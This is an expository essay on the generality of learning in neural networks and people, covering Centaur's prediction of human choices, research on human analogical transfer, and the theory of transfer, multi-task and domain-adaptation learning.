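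Buckner classifies inborn mechanisms by the range of inputs they respond to. A mechanism that makes an animal dart out its tongue only at flies is domain-specific, while a memory that can store any experience is general. Convolution, a network design that treats every small patch of an image in the same way, is a disputed case. In a 2017 debate, Marcus told Yann LeCun, who pioneered the design, that it builds in knowledge of the task. Buckner replies that it counts as general because the same bias helps with data that have nothing to do with space. Goldblum and colleagues successfully trained image networks on rearranged tables of advertising clicks, which fits his reply well.

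Buckner also notes that replication failures have cast doubt on some of the best-known infant experiments, so the evidence for inborn knowledge may be weaker than critics of deep learning suggest.

He does, however, recommend several partly independent network modules for memory, imagination, attention and other faculties, each with its own wiring or learning rule, so his position is not a pure one-network view. Like Minsky, he thinks a mind needs many parts. Unlike Marcus, he wants those parts to start without knowledge of particular subjects. If he is right, designers would still have to supply an architecture, but the system could learn its models of each subject through training.

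### One learning rule for many subjects

Rothschild (2026), in *The New Associationism*, considers what deep learning would imply about people if trained networks are useful models of human learning. Associationism is the theory that learning consists of forming and adjusting associations through experience, as when Pavlov's dogs learned to connect a bell with food. It lost support in the twentieth century, partly because critics thought it too weak to explain structured thought. Rothschild argues that this objection has nearly collapsed, because networks that learn by correcting their errors in small steps now use language, generate images and beat people at chess.

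These successes required engineers to turn each problem into one of guessing an answer and correcting the guess. With language, the network guesses a missing word, and the text supplies the correct one. With images, engineers add random noise to a picture and train a network to predict the noise. The trained network can then start from pure noise and remove it step by step until a new picture appears.

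Chess is harder because the result comes only after many moves. In temporal difference learning, the program estimates how promising each position is and moves that estimate towards its estimate for the next position. If it rates one position 0.6 and the next 0.8, and corrects by a tenth of the gap, the first estimate rises to 0.62. The program can then use its estimates to choose moves. A program rewarded for winning can therefore learn to act well largely by learning to predict well.

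Richard Sutton, who co-wrote *Reward is enough*, has said that supervised learning (learning from correct answers) does not happen in nature, pointing out that squirrels don't go to school. Rothschild replies that brains may construct the answers themselves. A brain can correct each prediction using what it experiences next, and dopamine signals in mammals closely track errors in predicted reward.

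He also distinguishes the slow adjustment of weights during training from how the finished network handles a new problem, which looks more like reasoning than conditioning. This matters for the one-model view because it means a simple learning rule can produce a system whose own workings aren't simple.

It is a big step from networks to human beings. Rothschild acknowledges that networks train on vastly more data than any person encounters, and that their success depends on architectures that no associationist imagined. A shared learning rule is also compatible with inborn biases about number, space or other people's goals. The success of deep learning removes an argument that people couldn't learn by gradual error correction, but it does not show that they do.

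### Predicting people's choices with one network

Psychologists usually write a separate theory for each kind of experiment. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, tried to cover many kinds with one trained network, called Centaur. They started with Llama-3.1-70B, the language model that Wong and colleagues also used, and trained it further on Psych-101. This dataset contains 10.7 million choices by more than 60,000 people in 160 experiments on memory, gambling, category learning and other subjects. The researchers wrote out each participant's session as text, and the network learned to predict the next choice. They kept the original weights unchanged and trained a small set of added ones, called an adapter.

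*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) reports that Centaur predicted new participants' behaviour better than theories designed for the particular experiments, and that it generalised to new tasks. Oh and Gobet trained fourteen smaller networks, with between 135 million and 14 billion weights, on the same data. They scored each network by the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the choice the person made, so lower scores are better. Their reproduction of Centaur scored 0.524, which corresponds to a typical p of about 59%.

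| | New participants, familiar experiments | 18 new experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Eight main networks after training on choices | 0.509 to 0.537 | 0.788 to 1.033 |
| Qwen3-14B, a language model without that training | 0.647 | 0.869 |

Network size made little difference on familiar experiments. With a large enough adapter, a network with 0.6 billion weights matched the one with 70 billion. On new experiments, the larger networks did clearly better, and only three of the fourteen networks beat Qwen3-14B, which had no training on Psych-101. This comparison puts the small networks at a disadvantage because they started from weaker language models. Even so, most of what they learned from 160 experiments seems to apply to those experiments rather than to people in general.

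Critics suspected that Centaur relied on shortcuts. If people often repeat their last choice, a network can predict them fairly well without understanding the task. Two studies, by Xie and Zhu and by Liu and Ding, found that most of Centaur's accuracy survived when they removed the instructions or left only the earlier choices. Each study covered only four experiments. Oh and Gobet ran a broader test on 27, using their eight main networks, and measured how much of the learned information remained:

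R = (ln k − loss with text removed) / (ln k − loss with full text)

Here k is the number of options and ln k is the loss from guessing at random, so R is 1 when the loss is zero and 0 at chance. Without instructions, R was 0.84. When the researchers also replaced details such as "a small white triangle" with "a shape", R fell to −0.12, and with only the earlier choices it was −0.26. The networks evidently used what participants had seen. The altered texts were unlike anything in training, which may explain some of the drop, but a network that relied only on earlier choices should still have scored higher.

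### Why prediction is not explanation

As with Wong and colleagues' programs, a close match to people's answers does not show that Centaur works as people do. Suppose a diner always picks the restaurant with the best reviews, which also has the longest queue. A program that picks the longest queue will predict every choice without using the reviews. Its predictions will fail only when the best-reviewed restaurant no longer has the longest queue.

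In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) criticise inferring human-like mechanisms from human-like performance, which they call the ascription fallacy. Centaur was trained to agree with people, so its agreement tells us little about how it works inside. They also tested other language models on the two-step task, a standard experiment on how people learn from rewards. These models weren't trained on the task and were given only a description of its structure, but their fit to human choices was comparable to Centaur's, and some of the differences were not statistically significant. This is only one of many tasks, but it was central to the claims that Centaur resembles people.

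Oh and Gobet agree that their networks explain nothing about how a person arrives at a choice. They propose using the networks to estimate the noise ceiling, the best score that any theory could reach given that people are partly unpredictable. If a psychologist's theory scored 0.60 on an experiment and the network scored 0.52, where lower is better, the theory would be missing some regularity in the choices. The psychologist could look for it in the cases with the largest gaps.

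Centaur and its successors support the one-model view with evidence that one set of weights can predict behaviour in many different tasks. They are weaker evidence about the generality of human learning, because the Psych-101 data do not track the same person across experiments.

### Whether training finds such weights

The argument from prediction identifies weights that would score well, but gradient descent does not compare all possible weights and take the best. It may find weights that score almost as well for other reasons. Suppose every line in the earlier example had a slope between −5 and 5. The network might learn the exact two-point formula, or it might learn an approximation that works for those slopes and fails at a slope of 50. If both make only tiny errors on the training lists, their losses will be almost equal, as with the square law and its fourth-power alternatives.

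Silver and colleagues do not guarantee how much experience an agent would need. They say the result depends on the environment, the learning algorithm and the inductive biases, and that someone could construct environments in which learning fails. Similarly, Rothschild notes that deep learning's successes came from problems that networks proved able to solve in practice. He adds that networks trained on physical systems that obey Newton's laws do not recover those laws, a failure researchers have studied with simulated orbits. Others have looked for several domain models inside a single network, because a low loss alone cannot show that they are there.

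## The case that human learning is less general than it seems

Advocates of the many-models and one-model views disagree about machines, but both treat human learning as the standard of generality. Some researchers doubt that human learning is so general. If people learn well only within a limited range and seldom apply what they learn in one field to another, the gap between people and trained networks is smaller than supposed.

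### People as specialists

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, argue for this position most directly in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (February 2026). They hold that evolution tuned people for tasks that mattered to survival, and that people mistake this range of abilities for generality because they can't perceive what lies outside it. Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the best human chess player ever, but who would lose to programs that are not particularly hard to write. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that he is good only by human standards.

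Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had already objected to this line of argument in December 2025, and Elon Musk agreed with him. They say it confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to act well in every computable environment. They consider the brain general because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

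That answer is correct, but it applies to machines too. A network with 70 billion weights of 16 bits each has at most 2^(1.12 trillion) possible settings. The number of ways to assign yes or no to every string of 50 bits is 2^(2^50), or about 2^(1,126 trillion), so the network can represent almost none of them. The relevant test, as with the no-free-lunch theorem, is how a learner does on problems that have a pattern. The chess example doesn't address this either, because it measures how well people do one thing. A mediocre chess player who also cooks, drives and speaks two languages is still a broad learner.

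Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to aim for what they call Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence instead of artificial general intelligence. Such a system could adapt to exceed people at any task people can do, and to do useful tasks that people can't. They leave open how to define "useful". They would measure progress by how fast a system learns new skills.

The result of that measurement depends on the unit. DeepMind trained AlphaZero on chess for about nine hours, during which it played some 44 million games against itself. A person who played 20 games a day for 50 years would play 365,000. AlphaZero therefore learns in much less time than a person but needs far more games. Chollet's definition of intelligence, which Goldfeder and colleagues consider the closest to their own, partly avoids this problem by accounting for the learner's prior knowledge and experience.

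One can doubt human generality without accepting the one-model view. Goldfeder and colleagues expect fast adaptation to require a variety of specialised models, and they think one AI should fold proteins and another should fold laundry.

### The general and the tumour

Psychologists have tested for more than a century whether learning one task improves performance on others. In 1901, Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth had people practise narrow skills and then tested them on similar ones. In one experiment, people practised estimating the areas of rectangles, then judged other sizes and shapes. Their improvement carried over only partly. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that improving one mental function need not improve even a closely similar one. This challenged the belief, held by many teachers at the time, that subjects such as Latin strengthened the mind as a whole.

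The best-known later experiments use a puzzle by the psychologist Karl Duncker. A patient has a stomach tumour that surgeons can't remove. Rays strong enough to destroy it would also destroy the healthy tissue on the way, while weak rays harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour.

Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, gave some people a story to read before they tried the tumour puzzle. In the story, a general wants to capture a fortress, but the roads to it are mined, and only small groups can pass safely. He divides his army, sends the groups down different roads, and has them arrive together. This is the solution to the tumour puzzle in another setting.

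| What people received before the puzzle | Number of people | Found the solution, at least in part |
|---|---|---|
| No story | 50 | 8% |
| The story and two unrelated ones, no hint | 15 | 20% |
| The story alone, no hint | 17 | 41% |
| The story, which they could reread, and a hint to use it | 47 | 76% |
| The story and two unrelated ones, with a hint | 12 | 92% |

These figures come from separate experiments, some of them very small. The contrast between 20% and 92% is the most informative because Gick and Holyoak assigned people to the two groups at random and changed only one sentence of the instructions, a hint that one of the stories might help. Both groups remembered the story about equally well, recalling about 32 and 34 of its 43 statements. Without the hint, 12 of the 15 people said they had not thought of using the stories. Two of the three who found the solution gave only part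 of it and said they hadn't considered the stories either, so perhaps one person in 15 noticed the connection. Bauernschmidt repeated the experiment in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* and found that people without a hint did no better than people who had never read the story.

Nearly everyone could apply the general's plan to the tumour once they knew that something they had read was relevant, but few thought of it on their own, so the difficulty was in model selection. Transfer can also mislead. In another of the 1980 experiments, people had to propose their own plans for the general, and 24 suggested sending small groups one after another down a single road. Ten of those 24 later proposed spreading the radiation over time, which would harm the tumour and the healthy tissue equally.

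People do better when the two problems look alike. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) note that beginners in statistics and programming often use earlier example problems as guides, but that people transfer solutions between different fields unprompted much less often. Studying more than one example also helps. In *Schema induction and analogical transfer* (1983), Gick and Holyoak found that a summary, a diagram or a statement of the principle added little when people had read only one story. People who read two stories and described what the stories had in common often worked out the general principle, and those who stated it well were more likely to solve the puzzle.

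Christensen and Schunn (2005) think the usual design underestimates people's ability because it presents the solution before anyone needs it. They let people get stuck on a problem before coming across a useful clue, and found that people used such clues without being told to. Gick and Holyoak had tried something similar with 20 people, who worked on the tumour problem for ten minutes before reading the story. Only 35% then found the solution without a hint, compared with 41% of those who read the story first.

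### Chess, music and memory training

Other research tests whether training can improve the mind in general, as exercise improves fitness. If chess lessons improved children's mathematics, or memory exercises raised intelligence, people would have a very general way to learn.

Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, pooled the results of such studies. They express each result as the difference between the trained and control groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread. On an intelligence test with a standard deviation of 15 points, an effect of 0.12 is a gain of 1.8 points. The choice of control group matters a lot. A passive control group carries on as usual, while an active one takes up some other engaging activity, so that both groups get attention and expect to improve.

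| Training | Far transfer, all control groups | Far transfer, active control groups only, corrected for publication bias |
|---|---|---|
| Chess, children | 0.13 (9 samples) | 0.01 (3 samples) |
| Music, children | 0.19 (36 samples) | −0.02 (17 samples) |
| Working memory, children | 0.13 (25 samples) | 0.01 (15 samples) |
| Working memory, adults | 0.12 (44 samples) | 0.00 (27 samples) |

Journals print positive results more readily than null ones. After correcting for this publication bias, Gobet and Sala conclude that such training produces near transfer, to closely related tasks, but no far transfer. They acknowledge that three samples are very few for a firm statement about chess.

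The result for music is disputed. *Cognitive enrichment through art* supports a rival analysis by Román-Caballero and colleagues, who looked only at children learning an instrument and found an effect of 0.26 on cognitive skills and school achievement. Literacy and short-term memory improved, but general intelligence and mathematics did not. *Effects of music training on executive functions in preschool children* (2025) reports a gain of 0.38 in impulse control across nine studies, whose results varied more than chance would explain. Young children who play music together have to wait their turn, so the gain in impulse control may be nearer transfer than it looks. Even if the positive estimates are right, the gains are modest and don't extend to every ability.

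These studies are evidence against the idea that the mind works like a muscle, but much weaker evidence against the many-models view. Someone who combines domain models well could still get no help with fractions from chess lessons, because a model of chess contains almost nothing about fractions. The tumour experiments are more relevant to the dispute because the earlier knowledge did apply to the new problem.

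### How far is far transfer?

In *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, Barnett and Ceci (2002) blame the long disagreement over far transfer on a failure to specify what makes it far. They describe nine dimensions along which transfer can be near or far. Three concern what people transfer: the kind of skill, the change in performance that the researcher measures, and the demands on memory. The other six concern the context, which can differ in subject, place, time, purpose, social setting and medium (a lecture or a hands-on exercise, for example).

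On this scheme, the fortress and the tumour are far apart in subject but close in most other ways, because people read the story and solved the puzzle on paper, minutes apart, in the same experiment. The hint reduced only the demand on memory and left the subjects as far apart as before, yet it produced most of the improvement. When a student uses a statistics course to question a newspaper's claim ten years later, the subjects are closer, but the times, places and purposes are much further apart.

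Barnett and Ceci conclude that there is substantial evidence of transfer under some conditions, that researchers have not tested other critical conditions, and that no single number can summarise far transfer. Gobet and Sala do give a single number, zero, and defend it by showing that results vary between kinds of training no more than they would by chance. But nearly all of their evidence comes from testing people after a course of training. Even if zero is right for those conditions, we may learn little from it about what a person can do with twenty years of experience.

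### Competence built over years

People can fail to use a story they have read once and still build up wide competence over years. They may need many examples of a principle before they recognise it in a new setting, as the 1983 experiments suggest, and they meet such examples in ordinary life. People also learn skills they can use almost anywhere, such as reading, counting and drawing diagrams. Someone with these skills can start on plumbing or tax law without noticing any analogy between the two.

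Detterman (1993), one of the strongest sceptics of transfer, concedes that the history of civilisation looks like a history of transfer, with new inventions coming from old principles, but argues that people seldom transfer what they learn. Others quoted in *Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer* maintain that transfer is everywhere for those who know where to look. These views can both be right if people rarely transfer anything in a given hour but do so often over a lifetime. Civilisation can also advance through transfer even if few people manage it, because once one person has made a transfer, everyone else can learn the result.

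Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, explains that people depend so much on one another because nobody can copy the contents of one brain into another. Instead, people teach, talk, write and divide up the work. A Go player can draw on more than one lifetime of play by studying games from earlier generations. Almost any child could become a nurse, a mechanic or a translator, but hardly anyone becomes all three, so much of what people call human generality is spread across a population.

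This defence of human generality weakens the many-models view. The more schools, books and language contribute to that generality, the less an individual's own ability to build domain models has to explain, and a language model also learns from what civilisation has written down. But culture can't explain everything, because people pick up unfamiliar video games and grid puzzles in minutes without a teacher.

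### Words heard and words read

Even if people are less general than they appear, they seem to learn from far less data than language models do. Griffiths compared a human life with the training text of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. That text contained more than 400 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Somebody speaking 150 words a minute without a pause would need over 5,000 years to say that many words. The figure is much larger for later systems whose makers published the amount of training text.

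| Learner | Words or tokens | Years of non-stop speech |
|---|---|---|
| A child up to about age 13 | up to 100 million | 1.3 |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 400 billion | 5,000 |
| Llama 3.1 (2024) | 15 trillion | 190,000 |
| Qwen3 (2025) | 36 trillion | 460,000 |

In the table, each token counts as one word, which overstates the models' word counts by roughly a quarter for English. Even so, Qwen3's training text contains more than 200,000 times as many words as a child hears.

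The figure for the child is also the limit in BabyLM, a yearly contest that began in 2023, in which researchers train language models on at most 100 million words. On the contest's language tests, the first year's winning networks outperformed some networks trained on trillions of words. Networks can therefore learn grammar and basic language understanding from far less text than commercial systems use. Much of the remaining text covers things no child knows, such as law, chemistry, programming and dozens of other languages, so the ratio of 200,000 to 1 exaggerates how inefficient the networks are.

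However, BabyLM's results don't show that networks match children. In 2024 the organisers found that entries that used more computation tended to do better, and one way to use more is to go through the same text many times. Children rarely hear the same 100 million words repeatedly. In 2025 the organisers limited entries to ten passes through the data. The contest's networks are also much weaker than children at using language to get something done.

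Word counts also leave out most of what children take in. LeCun has said in talks that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry 2 megabytes a second, the child has received about 115 terabytes of visual data, roughly as much as Qwen3's training text at four bytes per token. These bytes aren't all equally useful, though, because most of what the eye sees in one second repeats the second before. Children born blind also learn to speak, so vision can't be the main reason children need so few words.

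### Evolution as prior training

Another explanation is that children don't start from nothing. Griffiths suggests that evolution did the equivalent of pre-training, the long first stage in which a network learns from a huge dataset. If so, a network has to learn in training what people acquire partly through evolution and partly during their lifetimes.

He describes the two stages with an equation from meta-learning. Let θ be the weights a learner starts with, and let L_t be its loss on task t. The learner takes one step of gradient descent, with α setting the size of the step:

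φ_t = θ − α∇L_t(θ)

Evolution, or an engineer, then looks for the θ that makes the total loss after this step, Σ L_t(φ_t), as small as possible.

Suppose the learner has one weight, θ, and each task has an ideal value c, with a loss of (θ − c)². If α is 0.25, one step moves the weight halfway to c. In the learner's past environment, c was either 8 or 12. A learner that starts at 0 has losses of 16 and 36 after one step, while one that starts at 10 has a loss of 1 on either task. The second learner looks far more efficient, although both use the same learning rule and the same data. On a task unlike anything in that past, with c = 100, their losses after one step are 2,500 and 2,025, so the inherited start helps only a little.

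If evolution worked like this, people should learn quickly about faces, moving objects and other people's intentions, and more slowly about algebra, as Goldfeder and colleagues would expect. A newborn would also be like a partly trained network, so comparing a child with a network trained from scratch only by the number of words each has encountered would underestimate the network.

Evolution can have passed on only a limited amount of information. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, which hold roughly 750 megabytes at 2 bits each. The weights of a 70-billion-weight network take up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each, nearly 200 times as much. The brain has trillions of connections, so the genome is too small to list their strengths. It has to pass on something more compact, such as a brain layout, rules for learning and some early expectations. Writing is also only about 5,000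 years old, so evolution can't have trained anyone on legal texts or computer code.

A compact inheritance might still help people learn new subjects if it included a preference for simple or causal explanations, which the one-weight example leaves out. Nobody has measured how much of people's efficiency comes from such a preference. Networks also benefit from inheritance, because engineers spent decades finding designs that learn well, and Roitblat would count that work as part of the human contribution to what machines can do. The objection from evolution therefore narrows the gap in data, but by an unknown amount.

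### Three limits

Griffiths argues that the features critics find missing in machines come from people's limited time, computation and communication. People must learn fast because their time is limited. A person who needed thousands of examples to recognise a tiger would not have survived, and even a full life provides less than a million hours of experience. Engineers can often collect more data, so their systems do not need such strong inductive biases.

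Limited computation explains why people break problems into parts. A computer can solve a Rubik's cube from any position in 20 moves or fewer by looking up the shortest path in a gigantic table. The fastest people need about 50 moves. They memorise between a few dozen and a few hundred short sequences and work through intermediate goals, such as finishing one side. Their method takes more moves but fits in a short booklet. Griffiths argues that a system with enough computation would not need intermediate goals, because it could plan all the way to the end.

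The same reasoning could explain why so few people thought of the general. A reasoner with limited resources should choose the way of thinking whose expected benefit most exceeds the effort it takes. Suppose checking every memory for a useful analogy would bring a benefit of 10 and take 4 units of effort, while a quick attempt would bring 8 and take 1. The quick attempt is better, by 7 to 6. People who think this way will miss some analogies, and a hint will help them because it reduces the effort of searching.

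If Griffiths is right, building and reusing small domain models is a way to economise on data and computation, and a machine with more of both might reach the same breadth without it. But no machine has unlimited computation, and a lookup table that works for one puzzle is useless for the next, so machines that face many different problems may have to economise too. Griffiths also points out that all vertebrates share the three limits. Gazelles have short lives, small brains and no way to copy their memories, but they can't do algebra, so the limits alone can't explain what people can do.

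## How transfer learning and multi-task training work

Transfer learning and multi-task training both produce a single set of weights, so critics are right that they leave a machine with one model in the machine-learning sense. The extra training may still enable that model to do things it otherwise could not. How much it helps depends largely on how the tasks are related.

### Two optimisations in a row

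In transfer learning, engineers usually run gradient descent twice. Pre-training starts from random weights and lowers the loss on task A. Fine-tuning starts from the resulting weights and lowers the loss on task B, usually with much less data. If task B needs a different kind of answer, such as the name of a disease instead of an animal, engineers also replace the network's last layer with a new one that has random weights.

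Pre-training can give the network useful features, which are quantities it computes from its input. Suppose task A covers many laws of the form y = ax² + c, and the network learns to compute x² and ignore the other powers of x. To learn a new law of this kind, it then has to find only two numbers, a and c. From the points (1, 7) and (2, 22), a is (22 − 7)/(4 − 1) = 5 and c is 2, so the prediction at x = 10 is 502. A learner that has to consider every power of x up to the fourth has five numbers to find and needs five points.

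The weights a model starts with also affect which solution training finds. Take the function y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and a single training case in which both inputs are 1 and the answer is 4. Every pair of weights that adds up to 4 fits this case. Gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount here, so from (0, 0) it ends at (2, 2). If pre-training on a task where x₂ was irrelevant left the weights at (3, 0), it ends at (3.5, 0.5). Both solutions have zero loss, but when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, the first predicts 2 and the second predicts 3.5.

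If x₂ is irrelevant in the new task too, the right answer is 4, and the pre-trained learner is much closer. But if x₁ is the irrelevant input, the right answer is 0, and pre-training has made the learner's answer worse. Either way, pre-training has narrowed the set of solutions the search is likely to reach, so it works as an inductive bias that comes from data instead of a designer's choice.

### Which layers carry over

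A deep network processes an image in layers, each working on the output of the one before. The first layer nearly always learns to detect edges and patches of colour, whatever the network is for, while the last has one output for each category. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, measured where the layers change from general to specialised.

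Yosinski et al. (2014) randomly split the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into two halves and trained an eight-layer network on each. They then copied the first one to seven layers of one network and froze them so that further training could not change them. They added new layers with random weights on top and trained these on the other half's categories. With one or two copied layers, the new network was almost as accurate as one trained on those categories from the start, which classified 62.5% of the images correctly. Accuracy fell slightly with three copied layers and more with four to seven.

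Copying frozen layers into a new network can lower accuracy because the layers are too specialised for their original task or because they depended on the layers that were removed. Yosinski and colleagues separated these causes by copying a network's lower layers into a new network and training its upper layers on the same categories. Accuracy still fell when they cut the network in the middle, because neighbouring layers had come to depend on each other and training the new upper layers did not restore that dependence. Lost dependence accounted for most of the drop in accuracy at layers 3 to 5, and specialisation for most of it at layers 6 and 7. A failure with frozen layers therefore doesn't always mean that the earlier knowledge was irrelevant.

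When the copied layers could keep learning, the losses in accuracy disappeared. The networks then beat those trained only on the target categories by 1.6% on average, even though the target half had about 645,000 images. Networks that spent the same extra time training on their own categories hardly improved, so longer training can't explain the gain.

Transfer was weaker when one half of the data contained man-made things and the other natural ones, but both halves were still photographs, and all the networks had the same design.

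With language models, engineers often freeze all the original weights and train only a small adapter, as the team behind Centaur did.

### One loss for several tasks

Multi-task training uses one optimisation for all the tasks. If L_t is the loss on task t, the network minimises

L(w, v₁, …, v_n) = Σ λ_t L_t(w, v_t)

where w stands for the weights that all the tasks share, v_t for the weights that only task t uses, and λ_t for the importance that the engineers give to that task. The tasks affect one another only through w.

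The classic study is *Multitask Learning* (Caruana, 1997). Caruana's networks had one shared layer and a separate output for each task. He added extra tasks only to improve performance on one or two main tasks, so the extra outputs were of no use after training. The table compares these networks with the best network he trained on the main task alone.

| Main task | Extra tasks | Reduction in error |
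|---|---|---|
| Steering on a simulated road | Eight, such as locating the road's edges | 16% |
| Locating a doorknob in a camera image | Other measurements of the doorway | 24% |
| Telling single doors from double ones | Other measurements of the doorway | 31% |
| Picking out low-risk pneumonia patients | Predicting 35 laboratory results | 6–12% |

The pneumonia case shows why someone might train a network to make predictions that nobody will use. A doctor deciding whether to admit a patient doesn't have the hospital's laboratory results yet, so the network cannot take them as inputs. But the records of past patients contain these results, so the network can learn to predict them from age, pulse and other early measurements. To do this, it has to represent the patient's condition in more detail, which helps it estimate the risk of death. The gain was statistically significant for three of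 the five cut-offs that Caruana tried.

Caruana tested whether the extra outputs helped because of their content or for some other reason, such as adding noise to training, which sometimes improves generalisation. He shuffled the extra answers among the training cases, so that one patient's laboratory results became attached to another patient. The benefit disappeared in all his test problems, which is strong evidence that it came from the content of the extra tasks.

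Multi-task training can work by averaging out errors. If two tasks depend on the same feature, and the training answers for each reflect that feature with an independent error of typically 2 units, a network that uses both sets of answers can estimate the feature with a typical error of about 1.4 units. The training data doesn't have to specify which tasks are related. Caruana trained one network on 120 small functions of six variables and found that functions with more variables in common used more of the same hidden units, the elements of the shared layer.

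Some tasks did not benefit. A network that learned to predict a robot's sensor readings at four distances had 11% less error at eight metres than a separate network for that distance, but about 3% more at one metre, though that increase could be due to chance. Caruana sensibly advised using separate networks for the tasks on which they work best, which implies that a single set of shared weights is not always enough.

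### When one task harms another

Negative transfer is easiest to see in a single training step. Suppose two tasks share two weights. The direction that lowers the loss fastest is (3, 0) for the first task and (−1, 1) for the second. If the tasks are weighted equally, gradient descent moves the weights along the sum, (2, 1). A small step in that direction lowers the first task's loss but raises the second's.

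We can find the effect of a small step on each task by multiplying the matching components of the step's direction and the task's own direction, then adding the products. This gives 2 × 3 + 1 × 0 = 6 for the first task and 2 × (−1) + 1 × 1 = −1 for the second. If the step is 0.01 times (2, 1), the first loss falls by about 0.06 and the second rises by about 0.01. The total loss falls by about 0.05, so training appears to be going well even though the second task is getting worse.

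Different importance weights can remove this harm. If the second task counts double, the direction becomes (3, 0) + 2 × (−1, 1) = (1, 2). The products are now 3 and 1, so a small step helps both tasks.

However, reweighting cannot resolve every conflict between tasks. At the lowest point of the combined loss, the weighted directions cancel out, so a small change that helps one task will harm the other unless each has also reached its own lowest point. For example, suppose a model has a single weight w, and its losses on two tasks are w² and (w − 4)². The sum is lowest at w = 2, where each task has a loss of 4, although either task alone could reach 0. Training on one task after the other is no better, because moving from w = 0 to w = 4 reduces the loss on the second task to 0 but raises the loss on the first to 16.

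The conflict disappears if each task also has a weight of its own. The switch s played this role in the formula that represented both a line and a square. Negative transfer therefore depends on what the tasks must share as well as on the tasks themselves. A large network has ample capacity to keep conflicting tasks separate, but gradient descent still has to find weights that do so.

### Learning a bias from many tasks

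To say when practice on some tasks should help with others, we have to say what makes the tasks related. *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2000) assumes that all the tasks are drawn at random from one source, called an environment. In Baxter's example, each task is to tell one handwritten character from all the others. Slight rotation doesn't matter in any of these tasks, so a learner could discover this from some characters and apply it to new ones.

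The learner gets n tasks with m examples of each, together with a family of hypothesis spaces, and it has to pick one space, H. In a neural network, each setting of the shared weights corresponds to one space, and the task's own weights then select a function within it. The error of H is

er(H) = average over all tasks in the environment of (lowest error on that task by any function in H)

Baxter proved that, with enough tasks and enough examples of each, the average of these lowest errors across the training tasks is probably close to er(H). A space that suits the training tasks will then suit most new tasks from the same environment.

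For a network with k features and W weights to compute them, the number of examples that this guarantee requires of each task grows in proportion to

k + W/n

because the n tasks share the cost of learning the features. Let k be 10 and W be 10,000, and ignore constant factors. A single task then requires about 10,010 examples, while 100 tasks require 110 each. To rely on the features for new tasks as well, the learner also needs the number of tasks to grow in proportion to W, so 100 would probably be too few.

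This result answers part of Roitblat's complaint that people supply the hypothesis space, since here the learner picks it from experience. People still supply the family of spaces it picks from. Baxter calls this choice the hyper-bias and argues that it is often far easier than choosing the right features. Some hyper-bias is necessary, because if the family contains only the space of all possible functions, the learner has nothing to choose between and cannot learn any bias.

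The guarantee also covers only the average across tasks. If er(H) is 2%, at most one task in five can have a lowest achievable error of 10% or more, but the network may be useless on those tasks. The guarantee doesn't apply to tasks from a different environment, so training on handwriting guarantees nothing about predicting share prices. Redefining the environment to include both subjects wouldn't help much. The training tasks would still represent the new ones, but they might show that no small set of features works well for both subjects.

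### When the data change

A network may also have to work on new data without any labelled examples from them. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, use the example of a spam filter trained on the email of existing users, S, and then applied to the email of a new user, T. Everyone's mail is different, and the new user hasn't marked any messages yet. For a filter h, they prove that

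error on T ≤ error on S + ½d(S, T) + λ

The distance d depends on the filters in the hypothesis space. Take any two of them and compare how often they disagree on S with how often they disagree on T. The largest gap that any pair shows is ½d. The last term, λ, is the error on S plus the error on T of the filter for which this sum is lowest. If h makes 5% errors on S, ½d is 8% and λ is 4%, then h makes at most 17% errors on the new user's mail. (With a finite sample of messages, the bound has a further term that shrinks as the sample grows.)

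The proof is short. Call the filter with the lowest combined error h*.

1. On T, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where h and h* disagree.
2. They disagree on T at most ½d more often than on S.
3. On S, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong.

Adding these up gives the errors of h on S, the errors of h* on both S and T, and ½d.

Engineers can estimate d without any labels by training a classifier to tell the existing users' mail from the new user's. If it does little better than guessing, d is small. They cannot estimate λ this way because it depends on the right answers for T. For example, a new user might receive the same mix of messages as everyone else but want to keep what others call spam and discard the rest. Then d is 0, but a filter that is perfect for the existing users is wrong on every message for the new one. Any filter's errors on S and T add up to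 100%, so λ is 100% and the bound places no limit on the error on T. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) likewise notes that removing all the distance between the inputs may not be enough.

Once the new user has marked a few messages, the filter can learn from both sources by minimising α × (error on T) + (1 − α) × (error on S), which is again a weighted sum of losses. This mixture differs from the error on T by at most (1 − α)(½d + λ). In the example above, with α = 0.75, this limit is 3 percentage points. Setting α to 1 would remove the difference but leave the filter only a few messages to learn from. Ben-David and colleagues found that intermediate values of α did better than either source alone on a real task, judging whether a text expresses a positive or negative opinion.

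Baxter assumes that the tasks come from one environment, and Ben-David and colleagues require a single hypothesis that works well on both sets of data. If tasks are related in neither way, these results give no reason to expect transfer. They don't prove that it will fail, because a bound that permits an error of 100% is compatible with any result.

### How much data pre-training replaces

These bounds do not say how much transfer to expect between two real bodies of data. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured it for ordinary text and Python, a programming language. They trained some networks on Python alone, and pre-trained others on 24 billion characters of text before fine-tuning them on Python. For each fine-tuned network, they calculated how much more Python a network of the same size would have needed to reach the same loss from scratch. When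 Python was scarce, this amount fitted a simple formula:

D_T = k · D_F^α · N^β

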